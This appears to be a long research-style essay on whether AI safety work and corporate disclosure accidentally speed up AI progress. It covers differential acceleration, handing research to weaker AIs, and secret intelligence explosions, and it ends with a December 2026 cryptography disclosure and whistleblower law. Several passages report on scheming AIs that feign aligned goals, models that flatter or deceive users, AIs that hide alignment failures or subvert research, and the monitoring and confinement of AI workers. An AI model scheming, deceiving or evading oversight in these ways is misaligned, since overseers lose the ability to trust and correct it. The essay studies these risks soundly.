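A single delay to a training run may slow AI progress less than repeated delays in using new models for AI research. Anthropic recently put off the main training run of its next model by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that this pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates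 the effect. Anthropic has also said it will try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

If accidental speedups work the same way in reverse, saving six weeks on one training run would also bring dangerous capabilities forward by only a few days. Something that saves two weeks every time a company puts a new model to work on the next one would matter much more, and its effect would grow. A one-time gain, even a large one, would therefore be much less worrying than tools and methods that every generation of AI researchers would reuse.

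### The call to pace the frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published by employees of the leading AI companies on July 28, 2026, says that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace people's ability to understand or control them. Society may need "the option to buy time", but each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support international work on technical methods and forms of governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

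More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and senior staff at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, and Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

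The text does not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Support for slowing down came on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

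The statement concerns the pace of a whole industry, not whether one researcher should publish one paper. A signatory could still believe that their own accidental effect on AI's pace is negligible. Many signatories build frontier models for a living, so any acceleration they cause by accident is tiny compared with what they cause on purpose. The statement does support the premise that time near the onset of automation is unusually valuable, since people who see the unreleased models want the means to get more of it, though they may have mixed motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and startups can't. The think tank IFP supports some preparation but finds "pacing" a vague term, and warns that nobody yet knows how much automation will speed up AI.

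### Room to slow down later

Early acceleration does no harm if people regain the lost time later, when it is worth more. One participant in the forum debates calculated that people break even if they lose a year now but regain half a year later, when years are twice as valuable. If later years are worth more than that, the early acceleration was useful.

The time lost to an early advance could be regained later if the advance closes an overhang, a gap between what existing systems could do and what people have got them to do. Paul Christiano used this argument to defend his work on RLHF. He thought that without that work, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first but more abrupt later. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* imagined an ideal case in which someone presses a button that instantly completes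 half of all the remaining capabilities research, and nobody does any more until the date when that half would otherwise have been finished. Powerful AI then arrives on the same date as it would have without the button, but safety researchers get years with much better models to study.

The commenter thought that closing an overhang was clearly good only if someone was almost certain to close it anyway and closing it early had no further effect on capabilities. Real advances rarely meet those conditions. To meet the second, investors would have to see the improved models without spending more, and researchers would have to use them without getting new ideas. ChatGPT's launch did lead investors to spend more, even if it brought powerful AI forward by just one to four weeks, as Christiano estimated.

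A leading company could also deliberately restore the lost time by slowing down near onset. *Slowing AI*, a post about when to use a lead, points out that a company that uses up its lead now can't use it later. On this reasoning, an insight that stays inside a careful leading company might even help, because it lengthens the lead the company can later use for safety. The same insight in a public paper would help rivals catch up. But a lead is useful only if the company slows down, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. He wrote in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian countries. ChinaTalk is more optimistic, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if American companies held back their new models.

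The reply was stronger when safety researchers could learn very little from the available models. In late 2026 they have more to learn from those models than they can study, so getting the next generation sooner is worth less to them. Amodei thinks today's models are enormously informative and concludes that companies should slow down now. Lifland agrees about slowing down but thinks a year or two is far too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. So far, no law or binding agreement would restore the time lost when someone speeds up AI early.

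### What depends on concentration

The claim that few others would soon find the same idea is the only part of this argument that depends on there being few companies at the frontier. Even if fifty companies were approaching automated AI research together, policy, verification and safety research would still need time before it began, and a contribution that made it begin sooner would still bring forward what follows.

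But how much time we lose from a contribution depends on how soon someone else would have made it. Suppose a month near onset is worth ten ordinary months. If many companies are looking for an idea and one of them would find it within a week, publishing it loses at most the equivalent of ten ordinary weeks. If only one other company is looking and would need six months, the loss could be as much as five ordinary years. So the high value of time near onset can't make the concern serious by itself when others would soon find the same idea.

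Concentration may also make it easier to recover the lost time. *Slowing AI* argues that leading companies can coordinate more easily when there are fewer of them, and three or four companies could conceivably agree to wait, while fifty almost certainly couldn't. A few companies could therefore most easily make up for one person's accidental contribution under the same conditions that make it more harmful.

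## The view that some acceleration is worth causing

Some safety researchers want to deliberately improve the AI abilities that should help safety more than they help AI progress in general, an approach called differential acceleration. They expect AI systems to do most safety research before long, and they want those systems to become good at it before AI becomes dangerous in other ways. They accept that this approach may also bring powerful AI somewhat closer.

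Suppose that AI will be able to do safety research by itself in 30 months, and that AI capable of escaping human control will arrive in 36. That leaves six months for automated safety researchers to prepare. A project that improves the abilities most useful for safety research might bring automated safety research forward by four months and dangerous AI by only one. The automated researchers would then have nine months instead of six, and everyone else would have 35 months instead of 36. But if the project brings both forward by four months, the automated researchers still have six months, and everyone else has 32.

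### Handing over to weaker AIs

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Greenblatt and Stastny published in February 2026, is about a company that is running out of time and may eventually have to let AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny would give this work to AIs only slightly more capable than safety research requires, because they expect more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others.

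Ordinary commercial training may not produce AIs that suit this purpose. Companies have strong reasons to make AIs better at work that customers pay for and that is quick to check. They have much less reason to improve AIs' judgment on questions with little feedback, such as whether a plan for aligning the next model is sound. An AI could therefore become extremely good at AI research while remaining poor at such questions, and the company would then have to wait for a more capable and dangerous model before handing over safety work. Greenblatt and Stastny would rather train the missing skills directly, for example with forecasting, games that require decisions under uncertainty, and feedback from human experts.

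An earlier handover also gives the AIs longer to work before other dangers arrive. An AI working at 50 times human speed does about four years of human work in a month. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that, if the handover starts well, AIs with perhaps a month's lead over other developers would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks.

They attach several conditions. They assume that someone has separately dealt with scheming and anything else that would make tests of an AI's behavior misleading. They would much prefer more time to a rushed handover. They also warn against making AI more useful in general, since success would clearly accelerate AI progress. They would consider it only late in the process, and only if nothing else removed the obstacle. In a footnote, they add that improvements in alignment and judgment probably won't be specific to safety work, although improvements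 in other skills might be.

Greenblatt and Stastny's largest doubt is whether safety research requires AIs that learn from limited experience as efficiently as the best human experts. Such AIs could train on far more material than a person sees in a lifetime, so they might quickly become superhuman. Greenblatt and Stastny don't think safety research requires them, but they aren't confident, and their plan becomes much less attractive if they are wrong.

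### Advice to stop

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Dai (2026) hopes that better AI advisers would recommend a pause. An AI with good strategic judgment might realize that it isn't good enough at alignment or philosophy to improve itself safely, and could then help people negotiate a pause. Dai had previously wanted to improve AI's philosophical ability but now thinks this may be too hard. Strategy, like philosophy, provides little feedback, but its aims are clearer, and it builds on simpler kinds of planning that are easier to train.

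Dai prefers an AI adviser that helps people arrange a pause to Davidmanheim's proposal that AIs refuse to do capabilities research. AIs may lack the judgment to refuse, and companies could probably train the refusals away. The adviser wouldn't have to disobey anyone.

As Dai acknowledges, the plan makes sense only for someone fairly confident that AIs near human level are aligned. If they aren't, better strategy would help them take over.

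A commenter pointed out that many people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the ability to coordinate the world. This objection has become stronger since February, because the heads of several leading companies have endorsed a slower pace and no binding agreement has followed. An AI adviser could still help by designing an agreement that rivals would accept, but designing one is much harder than recognizing the danger. Other commenters expected strategic ability to improve along with general ability anyway, in which case deliberate work on it would do little good or harm.

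### Teaching models to judge arguments

A team at Redwood Research, in collaboration with Anthropic, is already trying to put differential acceleration into practice. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes conceptual questions as those that have no accessible right answer and no accepted method for finding one, but that people can still make progress on by arguing. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer. Since nobody can mark a model's conclusions on such questions right or wrong, the team tests how well the model judges arguments.

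One text in the dataset contains an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to a critique in the dataset, the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim comes in with the premise that all her beliefs are true. Three human experts rated the critique at or near zero on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

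The team has since added tests of logical consistency and decision theory. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, where random guessing scores 0 and the highest realistic score, in their view, is about 91. They argue that whether people deal with AI's risks in time depends largely on how early AI can help relative to when it becomes dangerous.

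They are selective about which skills to improve. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page recruiting trainee researchers for the project, concedes that many of the skills AI needs for safety work also cause AI risk, and that companies already train them. The team therefore looks for skills that ordinary training neglects or damages, for instance by teaching models to flatter their users. Trainees help build the datasets and test training methods.

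The main dataset isn't public, though Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that others can request access. But Nguyen, a member of the team, reported that Anthropic was strongly interested in an early version. If the work speeds up AI research, a leading developer may well be the first to benefit.

### Skills that both kinds of research need

In July 2026 a critic objected to this whole family of proposals, arguing mainly that AIs are bad at safety research for many of the same reasons they are bad at AI research. They weigh evidence poorly, struggle with messy conceptual problems, and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. The critic granted that philosophy probably matters more for alignment than for AI research, but doubted that anyone could make a model good at philosophy without making it better at messy thinking in general.

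There is good evidence that the obstacles overlap. METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and people at OpenAI still set the direction of research. Greenblatt and Stastny include some kinds of research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, among the skills a company could train. AI companies also need that skill to automate their own research.

A shared obstacle may still hold back safety research more than capabilities research, although automation makes this difference smaller. Suppose judgment takes up 10 percent of the time in capabilities research and 60 percent in safety research. A technique that halves that time makes capabilities research about 5 percent faster and safety research about 43 percent faster. The gain in safety looks worth the small speedup in capabilities.

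Now suppose AI agents have already made everything except judgment ten times as fast. Judgment then takes up more than half the time in capabilities research. The same technique speeds up capabilities research by 36 percent and safety research by 88 percent, so safety's advantage has fallen from about eight to one to less than two and a half to one. These figures are invented, and a shortage of chips would stop agents from speeding up the other work so evenly. But as AI takes over the easily checked work in both fields, better judgment becomes more valuable to companies racing to build stronger models.

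### Time and trust

The critic also objected that shorter timelines leave less time for slow work, such as campaigning for a pause or raising money for a new alignment technique. Better AI could help with some of this work, but the critic expected AI companies to benefit most in politics, because they have the strongest models and the most computing power to argue for what they want.

In the example at the start of this section, everyone loses a month and the automated safety researchers gain three. At 50 times human speed, each AI would do more than 12 years of human work in those three months. That could easily justify losing a month, even one of the especially valuable months near onset, but the extra time may be worth nothing if people can't trust the work.

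The critic thought AIs were more likely to lack trustworthiness than research skill. Current AIs can flatter users, behave dishonestly and depart from the principles their developers give them. Larger models will probably become better at research anyway, by default or because companies train them for it, but they won't necessarily become more trustworthy. The critic therefore recommended working on alignment directly, for example by stopping models from noticing that they are in a safety test. The critic argued that differential acceleration takes on unnecessary risk when other work looks equally promising, but did not claim to know that it does more harm than good.

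One estimate by Greenblatt and Stastny partly supports this. They think that on the current path, slightly more of the risk comes from handing over to AIs that lack judgment, competence or sufficient alignment than from handing over to schemers. For a careful company with months of lead time, though, they think most of the remaining risk comes from schemers. Careful companies are also the most likely to hand over early to a weaker AI, as Greenblatt and Stastny's plan requires. So the companies most likely to use differential acceleration well may be those for which AIs' lack of judgment is no longer the main problem.

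The plan offers an indirect solution, because if a weaker model has enough judgment for safety work, the company can hand that work to it before training a model that is more likely to scheme. But this works only if the company stops there. If it keeps training until a fixed date, or never hands over the work, it ends up with a model that is just as capable in other respects and better at strategy.

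In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests that companies could instead start by automating the alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal methods, then use the results to help automate conceptual research safely. Anthropic has tried automating the first kind, with an automated researcher that studies how weak models can supervise stronger ones. This order reduces the need to improve conceptual reasoning early, but it leaves the work that is hardest to check until last, when there may be little time for it.

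### Can such work succeed without helping AI companies?

Supporters of differential acceleration sometimes say that a small safety team is unlikely to help companies that already spend billions improving their models. The critic replied that it is hard to believe three things at once: that the team's work is tractable, it overlaps with capabilities research, and companies have already found all the easy improvements. If a small team can easily improve a skill that companies also need, then the companies have missed an easy improvement.

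Supporters could answer that companies have found the easy improvements in coding and mathematics, where they can measure success quickly, but have neglected conceptual reasoning. This explains why outsiders might make progress, but that progress would not necessarily be harmless, because companies could use it as soon as they learned of it.

If companies would soon have found the improvement themselves, finding it earlier does less harm but also brings less benefit, as with RLHF, so this argument doesn't help much either. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate from past progress that models will start to approach the ceiling on their main test in about a year. If ordinary progress continues at this rate, deliberate work can bring forward the skills that the test measures by only about a year.

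Supporters' most plausible objection is to the premise that the overlap is large. A technique might make models much better at judging philosophical arguments but only slightly better at choosing AI experiments. The critic said such examples would be persuasive, provided the technique didn't rely on something more general that companies could apply elsewhere.

The closest evidence comes from a 2025 paper by Cooper and colleagues, which compared ten pairs of models, one with "thinking" and one without. A model with thinking reasons at length before it answers. On one measure of how often models ranked arguments wrongly, thinking reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one, but all the differences were smaller than the margins of error. The researchers' best guess was that companies had trained thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that the gains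 didn't carry over to conceptual questions.

So training can improve some kinds of reasoning without improving others. But supporters need evidence in the other direction, that training on conceptual questions doesn't make models better at AI research. The models tested are also more than a year old. The same paper found that models with greater general ability were usually better at judging arguments, so the two abilities are related.

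The 2026 results suggest that conceptual reasoning can diverge a little from other abilities. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash did best among their own companies' models on many other tests, but not on the conceptual reasoning index. The critic's case relied on evidence that training on logic problems also improves performance on unrelated mathematics tests. Both findings could be right if improvements carry over more to similar subjects than to distant ones. AI research involves mathematics and code as well as arguments from weak evidence, so it isn't obvious how similar it is to philosophy.

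Researchers could test the critic's premise directly by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing power, one on conceptual arguments and the other on ordinary material. They would then compare the copies on new philosophical arguments and on the design of AI experiments. If the copy trained on arguments did much better at philosophy but no better at designing experiments, supporters would have good reason to reject the premise. If it did much better at both, they would have to show that the safety benefit was worth the acceleration.

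### From "let's think step by step" to reasoning models

The critic's main example of a simple trick with large consequences is the prompt "let's think step by step". In May 2022, researchers reported that adding this sentence to a question made language models write out their reasoning before answering. It raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from about 18 to 79 percent without any further training. In the critic's view, this harmless way to draw out an existing ability inspired new training methods and led to reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems at length.

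The connection is less direct than this suggests. Players of AI Dungeon had been getting models to write out intermediate steps for years. In January 2022, four months before the sentence became famous, researchers at Google reported large gains from showing models worked examples. By March, another group was training a model on those of its own written solutions that reached the right answer, a method much closer to how reasoning models work than any prompt is.

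OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It depended on large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning that leads to good answers, and on many problems whose answers a computer could check. The prompt supplied neither of these, so reasoning models would probably have arrived at about the same time without it, although they might have taken longer if nobody had thought of writing out intermediate steps.

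The example therefore shows that a trick for drawing out one ability can reveal something general, but it is only weak evidence that one safety team's prompt would give companies a training method they would not soon have had anyway.

A method for grading arguments might speed up AI more. Companies can already reward models for correct mathematics, but they can't as reliably reward good judgment on questions without checkable answers. Cooper and colleagues describe a method in which one model writes a new philosophical argument and another rates it using grading rules and a few arguments rated by experts. They say the ratings are fairly accurate. A company could try using such ratings as rewards in training, and could replace the philosophical arguments with proposals for AI experiments.

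The method might not work when used that way. Cooper and colleagues' 2025 paper warns that a model could do well on the dataset in meaningless ways, because long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong and model-written critiques are disproportionately weak. A model in training might learn to imitate the style of a good argument instead of its substance. If the method did work, keeping the dataset private wouldn't stop others from copying the method, since a company could hire its own experts to rate research proposals. The critic wanted teams doing this kind of work to invite outside criticism and decide in advance what they would do with a dangerous result.

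## The view that secrecy is now the greater danger, and what disclosure gives away

People who worry about speeding up AI by accident usually recommend saying less in public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, once agreed about the most advanced AI systems, because he expected openness to start an intense race that someone careless about safety might win. In the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he says he changed his mind because he now thinks the race is largely happening anyway, and that secrecy would leave far too few people to check whether the resulting AI is safe.

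On this view, the concentration that makes an accidental leak more harmful also makes a deliberate disclosure more useful. One more report changes little when hundreds of groups work on similar systems, but it may be most of what a government has to go on when three or four companies do the important work internally. Anthropic's redactions, for example, left outsiders unable to determine how much its progress has sped up.

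### A few dozen people

Kokotajlo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expects the company that builds it to hide it for some months while using it to build stronger AIs. The company's leaders would fear that the public would be alarmed, that rivals would race harder, and that the government would shut them down. They would probably tell the White House, partly because a president who already knows about the project is more likely to see a whistleblower as a traitor.

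A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AIs could be trusted, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of those people's warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, then calculated that it was safe. He expects arguments with similar stakes inside an AGI project, but he expects them to rely less on calculation and more on speculation.

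He thinks the most likely result is superhuman AIs that are misaligned without the people in charge realizing it. Some alignment failures are easy to notice and fix, but others lead an AI to hide the problem, and a single such failure could be catastrophic once AIs have wide powers inside the company. Even if the AIs were aligned, a handful of people would control them and could use them to seize power, or just to avoid a trial for reckless decisions they had made.

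Kokotajlo therefore wants company leaders to promise publicly that they won't build AGI in secret, and commitments and laws that would expose anyone who broke the promise. Once its models reached certain scores, a company would publish its best internal results. It would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes its AI isn't endangering the public, and let employees criticize it without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models the company uses internally. Kokotajlo guesses these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety problem. He doesn't want companies to release the models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

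Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) share much of this worry but want companies to tell fewer people. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, they argue that companies may stop selling their best systems altogether. An AI that can replace scarce researchers may be worth more inside the company than on the market, where rivals could use it too. They want companies to share a description of each such system, its test results and its safeguards with the staff who use it and with selected government agencies. In return, governments could offer companies better security or access to energy.

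Telling an agency reveals less to rivals than telling everyone, but it doesn't fully address Kokotajlo's worry. He expects the White House to already know the secret, and to bring in few outside experts because each one might leak it.

### Whether a company could keep the secret

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 forum post, calls a secret one "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". The writer gives good reasons to doubt that one could stay secret: satellites can photograph data centers, investors want to see customers, foreign spies would probably find out, and hundreds of employees would know.

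The writer's main answer is that most of the workers would be AIs. A company can record everything an AI does, erase its memory, and prevent it from leaving the building. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of agents, so few people would know enough to raise the alarm. The data centers wouldn't reveal much either, because those serving customers look very similar to those running research agents.

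A commenter thought a sudden jump in capabilities was unlikely and expected competition to make a small lead worth little, since cheap models can do much of the same work. The writer replied that progress could be smooth inside a company but look abrupt from outside if the company kept releasing models at the usual intervals while its research accelerated. The commenter added that if only one or two companies could do this, governments would know whom to watch. This seems right, but inspectors would still need to know what to measure.

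The evidence since then is mixed. The post's writer thought companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, but METR has since seen data on stronger internal models at Anthropic. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen to publish figures on how much of their research AI now does, which a company trying to hide an intelligence explosion would be unlikely to do.

An employee may also struggle to warn the public, because people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that they might dismiss a true one. Another commenter thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as the model's research output, logs of it working by itself, or internal correspondence. But rivals could learn from logs of an AI doing AI research how to do the same research, and more convincing evidence may reveal more to them.

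### What a rival learns

Suppose a company finds a way to train research agents at a tenth of the usual cost. It could announce that such a saving is possible, publish the agents' test scores, report what share of its research the agents do, or explain the training method. A rival would learn something different from each disclosure.

The rival learns from the announcement that searching for cheaper training wouldn't be a waste of time. The scores show how far behind it is and in which skills. The automation figures indicate whether it would benefit from handing over more of its own research to agents, and perhaps which parts. Only disclosing the method saves the rival the work of finding it. These categories overlap somewhat, since a score that everyone thought impossible also shows that something is possible.

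Two papers propose what companies should report. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March, describe 14 measures. The September paper on intelligence explosions by Chan and colleagues, a larger group with the same lead author, lists information that would help governments judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, notice when one begins, and tell whether people still have control. Sorted by what a rival could learn, the proposals look like this:

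| What a rival could learn | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| That something is possible | Reductions in the computing power needed to reach a given score; how far chips, data, long training runs and hard-to-automate tasks hold research back; incidents in which AIs tried to subvert research |
| How well a model performs | Scores on AI research tasks, compared with people and with mixed teams; tests for misaligned behavior; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; defects in AI-generated work |
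| How much research is automated | AI's share of research contributions; staff surveys; how researchers spend their time; number of researchers; AI's part in major decisions; division of computing power between activities; computing's share of research spending; what AIs may do without approval; rules for widening and supervising their use |
| How a method works | None directly |

Neither paper proposes that companies explain how they train their models, so reporting on automated research need not mean handing over trade secrets. But some of the reported figures could still help a rival decide what to research.

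In their March paper, Chan and colleagues rate the division of computing power as highly sensitive, and note that many leading companies stopped disclosing in 2024 how much they used for the first stage of training. If a company disclosed that it had moved a third of its chips from that stage to another activity, its rivals would learn that it expected more from that activity.

Information about bottlenecks could be even more useful. Chan and colleagues' September paper reports mixed evidence on whether a chip shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion. Much depends on whether researchers can test ideas in small, cheap experiments or need larger ones as models grow. Governments would very much like to know which is true, but a company that reported success with small experiments would also tell its rivals that the approach works.

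The March paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps published only as industry totals, on four measures: AI's part in major decisions, incidents of subversion, the division of computing power, and computing's share of spending. Industry totals would hide which company had found what. But if only three or four companies reported, each could subtract its own figures and learn roughly what the others were doing.

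Some information that a company calls sensitive would not speed up its rivals. The March paper gives incidents of subversion a moderate to high rating partly because they could undermine confidence in the company's products. Publishing salaries might invite criticism. These are understandable reasons for secrecy, but they have little to do with capability externalities.

The figures also have limits. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Outsiders need internal figures to judge whether the company has reached it, but the company collects those figures itself, and according to the March paper, companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Figures on the share of work that AI does could also give warning too late. If one human task, such as setting the direction of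 research, holds everything else back, automating it could greatly speed up progress while hardly changing that share.

### Whether the news alone speeds up rivals

Secrecy has one clear advantage if rivals speed up as soon as they learn something is possible. There is some evidence that they do, since rivals raced to respond to ChatGPT's launch even though OpenAI didn't explain everything about how it had built the product. But a launch also gives rivals a product to study, so it probably speeds them up more than an announcement alone would.

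Kokotajlo used to find this objection convincing. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. He says Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. In his view, secrecy would mostly keep information from the American public.

This is a good answer to the claim that an announcement would make rivals try harder, but it doesn't address the possibility that an announcement would help them choose what to try. Suppose a rival has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and testing each takes a month of scarce computing power. If the rival tests them one at a time, it takes five and a half months on average to find the one that works. Announcing only that one of the ten works may stop the rival from giving up, but it doesn't change that average. If the announcement also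 lets the rival rule out seven of the ideas, the average falls to two months.

So the harm depends less on whether a company admits to an advance than on how precisely the company describes it. "Our agents improved because we changed how we reward long experiments" leaves a rival with far fewer approaches to try than "Our agents now do half of our research." Kokotajlo's point about spies applies better to China than to a small company, which may have no way to learn of the advance except from the announcement.

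Kokotajlo's proposal to give ten thousand outsiders access to internal models is riskier than any of the reports. Someone with access to a model can train another one on its answers, as Chinese developers already do with American models. He wants companies to monitor the outside researchers heavily, which would help but would be difficult with so many people. A few trusted evaluators could do much of the same checking at far less risk, though they couldn't provide the range of opinion he wants.

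### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to announce a discovery without explaining it. They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They are withholding the names of the algorithms, their methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

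They also revealed more than the weaknesses' existence, saying that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Since two companies found weaknesses separately, success probably doesn't depend on a trick that only one of them knows. Two days earlier, a British official had confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms now in use, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

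Defensive preparations can also provide clues. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* lists Google's and Mozilla's announcements on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a widely used cryptographic standard. The companies may only have been following general advice, but outsiders could reasonably guess that P-256 was among the algorithms causing concern.

A small hint can easily reveal more than its author intended. The week before, the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he knew about a forthcoming Anthropic paper, posted its title as a hash, a scrambled code that is supposed to be hard to reverse. Someone had recovered the title by the next morning. That paper was about a different and largely theoretical result, so the leak did little harm.

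The December 5 announcement could still prompt other people to look for the weaknesses. Before the announcement, a team that used its models to search the same algorithms might have expected to waste its money. Now such a team knows that at least two teams have succeeded, and it can ignore the post-quantum standards. Trying may not cost much. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a model and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, in 60 hours for about $100,000. The withheld discoveries may have been much harder to make. OpenAI and Anthropic are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with such attacks, so imitators might have to use weaker models or build their own.

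People who protect data also needed to know, because organizations are unlikely to hurry through an expensive change if nobody tells them why. The two companies now plan to replace their own vulnerable cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Britain's official deadline is 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for everyone else, though 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

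The US government may have wanted less research as well as less publicity. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing, and argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two separate discoveries give this argument some support.

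Withholding the method prevents outsiders from checking the claim. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that when researchers have a complete attack, as with HAWK, they can send the code to anyone who wants to test it. Subtler results require experts to examine the argument. In December, the public had to rely on people who couldn't share everything they had seen. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details (LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*). Some people think the coverage exaggerated the danger, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether it did.

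Cryptographers have started to deal with this problem. CryptoPotato's *Cryptographers Call AI-Encryption Break Claims Overhyped* describes the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members review advances in code-breaking and advise on how to disclose them. A similar group could examine a company's evidence about automated AI research in private and publish only its conclusion. METR already does something like this, but only with each company's permission.

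Announcing a discovery without its method works unusually well in cryptography, because a tested replacement for the weak algorithms already exists and people who are warned know exactly what to do. If a company announced that it had nearly automated AI research, there would be no ready fix. Governments would have to pass laws or negotiate with one another, which takes much longer, while rivals could act on the news at once. So such an announcement does the most good if governments have already decided how they would respond.

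### What the law requires, and what employees may say

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework. Chan and colleagues' March paper quotes the part that covers internal systems. Each company must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Companies must also send regular summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

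New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for incident reports.

Under either law, a company could describe its approach to risk in detail without disclosing that AI agents do most of its research. Chan and colleagues' September paper finds that current reporting rules, including these two, either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Regulators may have more room to act than this suggests, though. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the US and the EU and found that most definitions of "deploy" could be read to include internal use.

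Where the law doesn't require disclosure, outsiders depend on what companies allow their employees to say. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Balesni had also worked on *AI Behind Closed Doors*. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

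The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee might break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. How much a disclosure could accidentally speed up AI depends on what the information was and who received it. A rival would learn very little about building stronger AI from a flaw in a company's monitoring, but could learn a lot from a training method. Either would do much less to speed up AI if it went only to an evaluator that kept it confidential. But employees who see colleagues lose their jobs after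 a dispute over talking to METR may tell evaluators less, whatever the real reason for the firings.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who can act on the report. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR, so it doesn't clearly protect employees who share information with them. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation begins, which information employees may share and whom to ask about the rest.

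## How soon someone else would have found the same idea

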